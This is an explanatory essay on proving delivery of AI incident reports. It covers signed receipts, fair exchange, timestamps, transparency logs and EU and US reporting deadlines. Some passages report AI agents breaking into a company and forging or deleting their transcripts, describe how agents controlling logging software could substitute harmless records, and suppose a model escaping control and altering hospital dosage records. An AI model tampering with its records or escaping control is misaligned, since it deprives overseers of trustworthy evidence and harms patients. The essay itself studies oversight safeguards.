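A year after the break-in at the hospitals, a court wants to know whether L told G about it. L says it sent report 17 within two days, while officials at G say they first read about the incident in a newspaper. Alternatively, both produce version 1 of the report, but L's copy mentions 400 patients and G's mentions 40. Resending the report settles neither dispute, because L and G have to convince a judge who saw none of the messages and knows that either could have edited its own files.

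*Automatic Methods for Analyzing Non-Repudiation Protocols with an Active Intruder* (2007) defines two kinds of evidence for such cases. Evidence of origin, which the sender produces and the recipient keeps, shows that the sender sent a message. Evidence of receipt, which the recipient produces and the sender keeps, shows that the message reached the recipient. In the simplest case, a signed message is evidence of origin and a signed acknowledgement is evidence of receipt (Zieglmeier, 2023, *Appending Data to Blockchain is not Sufficient for Non-repudiation of Receipt*). L's signature on the report therefore protects G, and G's signature on the receipt protects L. An unsigned automatic reply is much weaker evidence, because L could have forged it.

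| Dispute | Evidence that helps | Who must have kept it |
|---|---|---|
| G denies that it received report 17 | G's signed receipt | L |
| L denies that it sent report 17 | L's signed report | G |
| L and G disagree about the date | A timestamp from somebody else | Either |

If each side produces a different version 1, the judge can check G's copy against L's signature and L's copy against the hash in G's receipt. If both checks succeed, L signed two texts under one version number. G also needs to explain why it acknowledged one text and kept the other.

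A signature on the text alone does not show whom the sender addressed. *Cryptanalysis of the RSA-CEGD protocol* (2008) examines an exchange in which the evidence of origin was a signature on the document's hash and named neither party. A recipient could pass the document and signature to a third person, who would then hold valid evidence of origin from a sender who had never written to them. Similarly, if L misses H's deadline and G later forwards its copy to H, L could claim that it had notified H itself, because the signature would not show that L had sent that copy to G. L's signature should therefore cover the addressee as well as the report's number, version and date, and G's receipt should repeat all four.

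L and G could still put false dates on their own documents. A timestamping service prevents backdating without reading the report. L sends it a hash of the report, and the service adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, credits Haber and Stornetta with inventing practical methods for this and names RFC 3161 as an internet standard. A timestamp also helps if L claims that a thief stole its key in May and signed the report, because a March timestamp on the signed report shows that the signature is older than the theft.

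Under the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's law on electronic identification and trust services, supervisory bodies can grant timestamp providers "qualified" status. Courts presume that a qualified timestamp gives the right time and that nobody has changed the data since, according to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex. But a timestamp shows only that a text existed by a certain time. L could timestamp five different accounts of the break-in on the same afternoon, send none of them, and later produce whichever suited it best.

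### Why one side has to move first

L wants G's receipt in return for the report. Schunter (2000) calls this problem certified mail, which is one case of fair exchange. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) quotes Asokan's definition, under which an exchange is fair if either each party ends up with the item it expects or neither learns anything more about the other's item.

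If L sends the report first, G can read it and never sign a receipt. This can happen without dishonesty, since an official may hesitate to sign something that starts a deadline. If G signs first, L has a receipt for a report that it may never send. L could send an encrypted report, wait for the receipt and then send the key, but G would have signed for something it could not read. If G waits for the key before signing, it can again read the report and refuse to sign.

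No deterministic procedure that involves only L and G can guarantee fairness. Even and Yacobi pointed out the difficulty for the signing of contracts in 1980, and Pagnia and Gärtner are usually credited with the general result, from 1999. The core of the argument is short:

1. At the start, neither party can produce the item it wants from the other. If the exchange succeeds, both can at the end.
2. Each message adds only to what its recipient has.
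3. Some message is therefore the first to complete an item for one party, while the other party's item is still incomplete.
4. The party that has just received this message can stop.

The two generals could coordinate if every message arrived within a known time, but that would not guarantee a fair exchange. Even when the channel works perfectly, one party can take what it wants and leave without giving its part in return. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) assume such time limits and prove that a fair exchange still needs a participant whom all the others trust from the start.

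*Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* (Orzan and Torabi Dashti, 2008) showed that neither fair exchange nor consensus is always the harder problem when messages may take any length of time and parties may crash. Some ways of detecting crashes are enough for only one of the two problems, and which one depends on the method. Many researchers had believed that fair exchange was generally harder.

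Randomness can make an unfair outcome unlikely, but it does not remove the need for an outsider. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* defines a protocol as fair if, whenever party A can obtain party B's signature, B can almost certainly obtain A's. Its protocol relies on a judge, but honest parties never have to call the judge, who needs no record of earlier cases.

### Bringing in a third party

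The simplest solution is a third party, T, that collects the report from L and a signed receipt from G and forwards each only when it has both. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe an arrangement like this for two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same time. T has to handle every exchange, which makes it a bottleneck and, as Zieglmeier notes, a natural target for bribery.

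Asokan, Shoup and Waidner (1997), in *Optimistic fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, found a way to leave T out unless somebody cheats or crashes. Their protocol exchanges two signatures, and they also adapt it to encrypted data. For report 17, a simplified version could work like this:

1. L encrypts the report so that only T can open it, signs the sealed text together with G's name, the report number and the version, and sends it to G.
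2. G checks L's signature and returns a signed receipt for the sealed text.
3. L sends G the readable report.
4. If the readable report does not come, G gives T the sealed text and a receipt. T opens the text for G and forwards the receipt to L.

If the regulator refuses to sign a receipt, it cannot open the sealed text without giving the lab one. If the lab has sealed a page of nonsense, its receipt is worthless, because in court the lab must show that the report it produces matches the sealed text. In the full protocol, either party can end the exchange fairly within a reasonable time without the other's help. For example, if the regulator does not respond, the lab can ask the trusted third party to cancel the exchange, and the third party must then refuse to open the sealed text.

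This works well for selling a document but poorly for reporting a break-in at a hospital. L owes G the report whether or not G signs for it, and patients may suffer if G can't read it until it signs. L would do better to send the readable report at once through somebody who can testify to its delivery, since G's willingness to sign would then matter much less.

### Registered delivery under EU law

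Registered post has long provided this kind of evidence, and the eIDAS Regulation defines an electronic equivalent. The provider of a qualified electronic registered delivery service acts as T in every exchange. It must identify the sender with a high level of confidence and identify the addressee before delivery. It must also make any change to the data detectable and record the times of sending and receipt with qualified timestamps.

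Under the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, courts presume that data sent through a qualified service are intact, that the identified sender sent them, that the identified addressee received them, and that the dates and times are accurate. If G denied receiving report 17, it would normally have to produce evidence against the presumption, while L could rely on the provider's records. If L uses a service without qualified status, a court cannot reject the evidence solely for that reason, but L does not get the presumption.

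The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1944* (2025) requires a provider to establish the recipient's identity with a very high level of confidence, for instance through an in-person visit, a European Digital Identity Wallet or a suitable certificate. The provider must also produce evidence of each delivery event and archive that evidence or its hash. Providers that follow the listed standards are presumed to meet the Regulation's requirements, but providers may also show compliance in other ways.

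L cannot choose this route on its own, because the provider has to identify G before delivering anything. The presumption also concerns receipt by G as an organisation, so the report may still be unread. And because the presumption is a rule of EU law, an American court hearing a dispute over a report under California's SB 53 would not have to follow it.

L might instead publish the report where G can always find it, such as on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers copy. Zieglmeier rejects, for two reasons, some designers' claim that a recipient cannot deny receiving what anyone can download. A confidential report has to be encrypted before it goes on the ledger, and G can then deny receiving the key. If the report is not confidential, G can say that its connection was down, and nothing obliges it to try again.

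He adds that nobody should have to download whatever a stranger posts, since it might be illegal material. This last argument is weaker for a public authority, because the law could require G to check a register every morning. G could still say that it had not read the report, but it would be admitting that it had neglected its duty.

### A list that can only grow

Each receipt or timestamp covers only one document, so it does not show whether L filed other versions or whether G has quietly changed its register since. A transparency log, an append-only public list with built-in checks, can help reveal both.

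Certificate Transparency is the established example. Websites prove their identity with certificates issued by companies called certification authorities. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs of these certificates, which the bank can search for any it did not order. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates. Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism could log any kind of data, which would include incident reports or labs' published safety policies.

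The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row combines the two below it. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                  r
          c1              c2
      b1      b2      b3      b4
    a1  a2  a3  a4  a5  a6  a7  a8
```

Write H for the hash function and ‖ for "followed by". The hashes are then

a6 = H(0 ‖ entry 6), b3 = H(1 ‖ a5 ‖ a6), c2 = H(1 ‖ b3 ‖ b4), r = H(1 ‖ c1 ‖ c2)

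and likewise for the others. The markers 0 and 1 keep entries apart from combinations of hashes. Without them, somebody could write a5 and a6 one after the other and pass the result off as an entry, because its hash would be b3.

The top hash, r, called the root, depends on every character of every entry. The operator regularly signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement is called a tree head.

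**Proof of inclusion.** If report 17 is entry 6, L can check that it is in the log without downloading the other seven entries. The operator sends L three hashes, a5, b4 and c1, and L does the rest:

1. Compute a6 from its own copy of the report.
2. Combine a5 and a6 to get b3.
3. Combine b3 and b4 to get c2.
4. Combine c1 and c2, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the results match, the log contains exactly L's text. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of twenty hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

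**Proof that the log only grew.** Suppose G saved the tree head when the log had six entries. The root was then H(1 ‖ c1 ‖ b3), because c1 covers the first four entries and b3 covers the other two. Now the log has eight entries, and the operator sends G the hashes c1, b3 and b4. G combines c1 and b3 to check the old root, then combines all three to check the new one:

old root = H(1 ‖ c1 ‖ b3)

new root = H(1 ‖ c1 ‖ H(1 ‖ b3 ‖ b4))

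Both roots are computed from the same c1 and b3, so the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, c1 would be different and at least one of the checks would fail. Such a proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for n entries, or 21 for a million.

When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as evidence of the submission. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later demand a proof of inclusion, and if the operator cannot supply one, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. If G ran a log of incident reports, the timestamp would be G's receipt. G could still refuse to issue one, but L would find out at once and could submit the report to another log, much as certification authorities submit one certificate to several logs.

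The operator can be held liable only for what it has signed. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) points out that the signed timestamp for a certificate covers the certificate's fields but not the chain of other certificates submitted with it, so nobody can hold the operator liable for the chain. A receipt for report 17 that omitted the attachments would have the same weakness.

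The operator should also save an entry before signing for it, as G does before sending an ordinary acknowledgement. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much this slows a prototype that issues signed receipts for decisions by AI systems. With four parallel workers, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it signed before the data had safely reached the disk, and about 240 when it waited. The usual delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. That slowdown would be serious for a busy AI service but negligible for a register that receives a few reports a day.

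### Different lists for different readers

A dishonest operator can keep two logs. It can show G a log in which report 17 lists the agent as "contained" and show H one in which the same report lists it as "escaped". Both trees are correctly built, so all proofs of inclusion and growth succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedies to other work.

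G and H can uncover the deception only if they compare tree heads, and the operator may be counting on them not to. If both logs have eight entries but different roots, the operator's two signatures prove that it kept two lists. If one log is longer, G and H can ask the operator to prove that the longer log grew out of the shorter one, which it cannot do.

Independent witnesses can do this routinely. Each witness keeps the last tree head it signed. When the operator publishes a new one, the witness asks for a proof that the log has only grown since then, and signs the new head if the proof is valid. G and H accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

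A log with four witnesses should require three of them to sign each tree head. Two conflicting tree heads would then need six signatures, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both, and one corrupt witness could not enable the deception alone. The log can also keep running if one witness is offline. If only two signatures were required, the operator could get one list signed by two witnesses and a conflicting list signed by the other two, without any witness doing anything wrong. For a log of incident reports, the witnesses could be universities, courts or regulators in other countries. They see only hashes, so they learn nothing about the reports.

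Beshane's prototype has no witnesses. It groups records into signed Merkle trees, each linked to the one before, and Beshane warns that whoever controls the signing key can still keep two histories unless users compare tree heads or rely on an outside witness. A hash chain, a simpler log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, has the same weakness. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, uses a hash chain to record which evidence an AI-assisted audit relied on, and any change within a sealed chain is detectable. But an organisation that holds the only copy can rewrite an entry and recompute all the later hashes, and an outsider can notice only if they kept one of those hashes from before the change. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which designs a ledger for public participation in AI governance, therefore suggests periodically registering the organisation's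 log with an outside transparency service.

### Logging a confidential report

An incident report may name patients or describe a security hole that L has not yet fixed, so L cannot publish it. L could log only the report's hash, but as Beshane warns, a hash does not hide information that a reader can guess. For example, a short form with five levels of severity, 27 countries, 365 possible dates and ten standard causes could be filled out in only 492,750 ways. An ordinary computer could hash them all within seconds and find the match.

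Adding a salt, a long random number that L keeps secret, prevents this:

1. L draws a fresh 128-bit salt s for version 1 of report 17.
2. L logs H(s ‖ report), together with the report number, the version and the addressee.
3. L sends the report and s to G over a private channel.
4. G computes the same hash and checks that it is in the log.

Anyone testing a guess would now also have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts. In a dispute, either L or G can show the judge the report and the salt, and the judge can compare their hash with the log. L needs a new salt for each version. Otherwise, someone who learnt the salt for version 1 could use it to test guesses about version 2.

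L can also divide the report into fields and give each field its own salt. It could then prove to a newspaper when the break-in began without revealing how the agent got in. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives a reason to keep such details separate, which is that an attacker might target a system that has to report incidents simply because the report would disclose confidential information. Investigators therefore need some evidence that a report should not reveal.

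The log still shows that L filed something with G on a certain day, and a sudden run of entries would attract attention. L could hide the timing by adding dummy entries, but these would make the log harder for everyone else to use.

G cannot read the report from its salted hash in the log, so L must also send the text and the salt in a private message, which may get lost like any other. If it does, G can see that the log has an entry addressed to it with no matching report the next morning, and ask L for another copy.

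### True reports and missing ones

The main objection is that a log proves too little. In Brömme's account, a logged hash shows that a text existed in a certain form by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. A hash does not show who wrote the text or whether it is true. It also does not show that the record is complete, because L can leave out an incident.

AI agents make this objection more pressing because they may tamper with the records a report depends on. Brömme designed his system after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Investigators found that some agents had tried to forge, edit or delete parts of their transcripts. He proposes hashing selected messages, approvals and commands as they occur and registering the hashes outside the agents' reach. Agents could then not rewrite those records unnoticed. But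 agents that controlled the recording software could suppress the real message and have a harmless one logged in its place. He presents the design without tests. *Beyond Predictable Paths* still describes the completeness and reliability of incident reports as an open research question.

Certificate Transparency partly addresses the problem of missing entries. It was designed for browsers to reject certificates that are not in a log, which gives certificate authorities and website owners a strong reason to log them. Incident reporting lacks this incentive because nothing stops working when L fails to log a break-in. A regulator could rule that a report counts as filed only once it is in the log, but this would affect only the incidents that L had already decided to report. Evidence of other incidents has to come from elsewhere, such as affected hospitals, former employees or gaps in the numbering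 of L's reports.

Even so, a log makes some lies harder to maintain, because L has to commit to an account before it knows what others will find. If L logs a report of 40 patients in March and the hospitals' records later show 400, L cannot claim that it reported 400. The hospitals can log salted hashes of their accounts in the same week, so that neither side can adjust its figures after seeing the other's. If a hospital has logged an incident involving L's agent but L has logged nothing, G knows to ask L about it.

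## What reporting laws and codes say about delivery and confirmation

A dispute about report 17 is easier to settle if the law specifies where the report must go, when it is due and what counts as having reported. AI reporting laws are precise about most of the sender's duties, including deadlines in days or hours and what a report must contain. They are much less precise about the recipient's duties, so a lab can follow every rule and still not know whether its report arrived.

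### High-risk systems in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must report every serious incident. This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
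- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains how the Commission reads these duties. The provider must report immediately, and at the latest 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious incident that harms people's collective interests across several member states. If the provider doesn't yet know everything, it should send an incomplete report on time.

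The draft is unclear about whose awareness starts the two-day clock. In one paragraph it is the provider's, and in another it is that of the "provider/deployer", where the deployer is the organisation using the system. Suppose a hospital notices on Monday that L's system has failed, but its email to L never arrives. If the hospital's awareness starts the clock, L's two days end on Wednesday, before L has heard of the incident.

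For messages between deployer and provider, the draft does have a rule for when no answer comes. A deployer that finds a serious incident must inform the provider within 24 hours, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer should consider it unreachable and take over its duties. The time limit for an answer works like the timer in the resending routine, except that when it runs out, the hospital reports to the authority itself. This is safer because the authority still gets a report if L never received the email, though it may get two if L received the email and only its answer got lost.

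The draft has no such rule for the provider's report to the authority. Once a national market surveillance authority receives a report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also tell the bodies responsible for fundamental rights about incidents that concern those rights, and the Commission must be told immediately of every serious incident. L must react to the authorities' communications within 24 hours, but the draft does not require anyone to tell L that its report has arrived.

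L most needs a confirmation when it wants to repair the system. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The draft counts software updates, configuration changes and changes to log files as possible alterations. Suppose L emails the authority on Monday that it will install a repair on Tuesday, and the email gets lost. L then alters the system without having informed the authority, although it believes it has complied. If L instead waits for an answer that no rule requires the authority to send, the hospital has to keep using a faulty system or do without it.

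The accompanying form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), comes closer to the record-keeping that L and G need. It distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports, and one kind of final report states that the incident turned out not to be reportable. The sender of an initial or follow-up report also gives the expected date of the next one, so the authority can notice if it does not arrive.

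The form also has a field for the authority's reference number. L can't fill this in on its first report, because the authority has not assigned a number yet, and can fill it in on the second only if the authority has replied by then. The form has no field for L's own incident number, which L could have used from its first report. If the hospital and L both report the same incident, a clerk therefore has to match the two reports by their dates and descriptions.

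### A new date and a new address

When the European Commission issued its draft guidance, it expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). The AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

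It is less clear whether these dates also apply to incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as dates for Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The timeline in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for provisions not yet in application, which, read literally, would include Article 73. But Chapter III also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and until those rules apply there may be no system for Article 73 to cover. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) refers more broadly to "obligations on high-risk AI systems", which supports the later dates. A provider with a system already on the market would be wise to have a reporting procedure before those dates.

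The Omnibus also changes where some reports go. Under the original rule, L reports to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, is now solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It is also solely responsible for systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. According to Abreu Advogados, providers of these systems report serious incidents directly to the AI Office.

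The AI Office is responsible for systems that companies build on their own models, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes exceptions, including systems used in critical infrastructure. If L sells both a recruitment tool and a tool for running power grids, built on the same model, it would have to report their failures to different offices. An employee following instructions written in 2025 would send a report about the recruitment tool to a national authority instead of the AI Office. That authority might forward it, but L could not rely on this, and the days until someone noticed the mistake would count against the deadline.

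### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 matters more to most large labs than Article 73. It covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most advanced models on the EU market. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

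The phrase "without undue delay" sets no specific deadline. A lab that wants specific deadlines can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that signatories can use to show they comply with the Act. Commitment 9 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets the following deadlines for a first report, shown beside those in Article 73.

| Harm | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
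|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

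The Code's reporting deadlines start when the lab becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after it learns of the incident. A lab could delay the deadlines by investigating slowly, but only until it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The Code allows later reports "in exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define them.

A first report has to cover seven items:

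1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the material that shows the model's involvement
6. what the lab has done or will do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

An analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as near misses, may come later. If L does not know something yet, it must say so in the report. This helps the AI Office distinguish information L doesn't have yet from text that is missing by mistake. If L just left "end date" blank, that could mean that the break-in is continuing or that a file did not upload properly.

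While an incident remains unresolved, L must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, which is when L has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the risk. At first only L knows the resolution date, so the AI Office cannot calculate the final deadline until L reports that date.

The four-weekly updates also offer some protection if the first report is lost. Each one updates and adds to the information in that report, so the next update can replace it. But the replacement may arrive four weeks after the first report, which was due within two days.

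The Code's recital on serious incidents also warns that information about what led to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a lab becomes aware of the incident. For example, an agent's activity log may be stored for only a week, or half of it may be on a customer's computer. If L deleted a log before writing report 17, no acknowledgement between L and G can recover it. Signatories therefore commit to tracking and documenting relevant information before any incident happens, and to keeping it for at least five years.

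Labs also commit to telling customers, users and companies that build on their models how to report incidents directly to the lab or the authorities. One lost message is then less likely to keep everybody uninformed, but the AI Office is more likely to receive several reports of the same incident. A lab may also combine similar incidents in a single report. Because there may be more or fewer reports than incidents, G cannot reconcile its list with L's just by counting.

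### Where the receipt would come from

Neither Commitment 9 nor the European Commission's filing instructions require the AI Office to confirm that it has received a report. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* require labs to submit serious incident reports through EU SEND, a secure platform for exchanging documents, and describe it as ensuring the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of the documents sent.

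The European Commission's competition department uses the same platform. According to the department's *EU SEND* page, the platform encrypts messages, uses checksums to verify that they have not changed, and makes them traceable. A lab can presumably see that an upload succeeded, which is the lowest kind of receipt discussed earlier. The department also warns that its staff will not open links in a message or treat the linked documents as part of the submission. If the AI Office does the same, a lab that uploads a short message with a link to report 17 could have a record of a successful transmission without having submitted the report.

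The European Commission has stronger technology available in eDelivery, a set of specifications for exchanging documents between organisations. According to the Commission, eDelivery requires the recipient to send a digitally signed acknowledgement for every message. The Commission's descriptions of the EU SEND platform do not mention such an acknowledgement. If EU SEND does not already produce one, the AI Office could add it without changing the law.

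Members of the public are better off in one respect. PPC Land reports that the AI Office's online tools generate a reference number for each complaint, and that the Office tells complainants if the matter falls outside its remit. L would likewise need to know that the Office has registered report 17 and that the report went to the right place.

The Commission published a separate form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its fields follow Commitment 9. The law firm act legal would expect the form to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without that field, an official who opens an update after the first report has gone missing may mistake it for a new case. L can prevent this by writing the incident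 number, the version and the date of the previous report at the top.

### California and New York

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents, which fall into four groups:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
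- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California's reporting triggers are narrower than the EU's in some respects. For example, a break-in that physically harms nobody may be a reportable cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice but not a critical safety incident in California. But California's deception trigger requires only a demonstrated increase in risk, not actual harm.

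A developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The law requires Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism, open to developers and the public, that covers four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. This list is much shorter than the EU's and has no separate item for the number of victims or the cause, though a developer can include them in the description.

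If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to disclose it to an authority "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which may be the police or another public safety agency instead of Cal OES. This gets urgent news to people who can act on it, but L must choose the authority during an emergency. It is also somewhat unclear whether a 24-hour disclosure to the police replaces the 15-day report or comes in addition to it. Filing both removes the doubt and takes little extra work.

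After its first report, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report". Because amending is optional, Cal OES cannot assume that an unamended report is still correct. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. If L corrects 40 patients to 400, each of these recipients may be left with the old figure, because the law doesn't require Cal OES to forward the correction.

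Cal OES must review every report from a developer, but it has no duty to acknowledge one. The same law does require confirmation inside the company. A developer that informs its employees of their whistleblower rights by annual notice must make sure that each notice "is received and acknowledged". Large developers must also send monthly updates to an employee who has reported a danger through their internal process.

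L cannot easily check in other ways either, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the summaries that Cal OES must produce each year from 2027 are anonymous and aggregated. If a summary counted no incidents, L would know that something had gone wrong, though possibly more than a year later. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to a million dollars per violation. The law does not specify whether a report that L sent on time and Cal OES never received counts as a failure.

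Cal OES may also designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow that rule then complies with the state law by complying with the federal one, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to California. If the declaration never reaches Cal OES, its staff will wait for reports that the developer believes it no longer owes.

New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. California allows five times as long for the same report, so a lab covered by both laws has to plan around New York's deadline.

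### A reply written into law

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, shows that lawmakers can impose a duty to answer. It covers organisations that provide important services, such as energy companies and hospitals. Under Article 23, an organisation that suffers a significant incident must report it to a national computer security incident response team or to the competent authority. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

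The recipient must respond without undue delay, and where possible within 24 hours of receiving the early warning. The response must include initial feedback on the incident and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage. Because giving feedback requires reading the warning, the response confirms that the warning was read as well as delivered.

The words "where possible" make silence harder to interpret. Suppose the channel loses one message in ten in each direction and the authority answers 90 per cent of the warnings it receives within a day. The sender then hears nothing within a day for 27 per cent of its warnings, and the authority has received 63 per cent of those. If the authority always answered within a day, the figures would be 19 and 47 per cent. The softer rule therefore causes more unnecessary telephone calls, but it still gives the sender a time after which calling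 makes sense.

The Commission's proposed amendments to NIS2, part of a wider package, were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### One incident under several clocks

Suppose that in 2027 L's most advanced model escapes its control, breaks into a Belgian hospital's computers and alters the records of medication doses. A patient receives the wrong dose and is injured. The hospital discovers this at nine in the morning on Monday 1 March and tells L. At nine on Wednesday, L's engineers find that their model was responsible, which nobody had suspected until then. Assume that L has signed the Code of Practice and that both American laws cover the incident. Article 73 does not apply, because the hospital is not a customer of L's and was not using a high-risk AI system.

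| Deadline, Brussels time | What is due | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | The hospital's early warning | NIS2, 24 hours |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | The hospital's fuller notification | NIS2, 72 hours |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | L's disclosure to a suitable authority, if people are still in danger | SB 53, 24 hours |
| Friday 5 March | L's first report to the AI Office, if the disruption is serious and irreversible | Code of Practice, 2 days |
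| Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | L's report to New York | RAISE Act, 72 hours |
| Monday 8 March | L's first report to the AI Office in any case, as a cybersecurity breach | Code of Practice, 5 days |
| Thursday 18 March | L's report to Cal OES | SB 53, 15 days |
| Friday 2 April | L's first update, if it filed with the AI Office on 5 March | Code of Practice, 4 weeks |
| Sunday 4 April | The hospital's final report, if its notification went in on 4 March | NIS2, 1 month |
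| Saturday 19 June | L's final report, if it resolves the incident on 20 April | Code of Practice, 60 days |

The hospital has to send its early warning a day before L knows that its model was involved, so the Belgian authorities open a case that does not mention L. Unless somebody connects that case with L's later reports, Europe has two separate records of the same break-in.

L could easily miss the 5 March deadline. The disruption is irreversible only if the hospital can't restore its records, and the hospital may need a week to find out. If it learns on 10 March that the backups are gone too, L's two days will already have passed, because they began when L discovered its model's involvement. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's draft guidance advises providers to send an initial report when they can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible. L should do the same and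 file by Friday.

L also needs a shorter timer to meet the short deadlines. If it resends once a day, it can make only one attempt within California's 24 hours, and its chance of getting an acknowledgement is 81 per cent even if the authority always sends one. Three attempts an hour apart raise that to 99.3 per cent if losses are independent. A telephone call is better, since the 24-hour rule is meant to reach somebody who can protect people. New York's deadline falls on a Saturday morning, so L should file by Thursday if it wants an official to reply before the deadline.

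The reports will also describe the incident differently. L may know of one injured patient by Thursday and three by the following Monday, and may learn how the model got in by 18 March. If L files each report on the last day allowed, California gets the most complete account, and New York may be left with the least complete one unless L sends it an update. L can avoid this by treating all its reports as versions of one record, giving them the same record number, and sending each new version to every authority that has an older one.

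### Whether regulators should have to acknowledge reports

Requiring regulators to acknowledge every report gives L a reason to send another copy when it hears nothing, whereas L learns nothing from the silence of a regulator that never replies. The requirement also helps L discover that it has used a wrong address, which matters while the AI Omnibus is moving some reports from national authorities to the AI Office.

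Some provisions already depend on receipt. A market surveillance authority's seven days start when it receives a report, so L can work out when they end only if the authority tells L the date of receipt. Under the European Commission's code, a lab can use one of its newer models as a safe reference for assessing others only if the AI Office has received that model's safety report. Without a receipt, the lab can't directly know whether it meets that condition.

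Confirming reports would take agencies little work, though they may object that they lack the staff. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter described the AI Office's staff as exceptional but few, and constantly facing urgent deadlines. They also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules for models with systemic risk. If each of 15 companies had two unresolved incidents, the four-weekly updates would produce 30 reports every four weeks, or one or two per working day. Staff could reply personally to that many in little time. High-risk systems may produce far more reports across 27 countries, but an automatic receipt with a case number would cost almost nothing per report.

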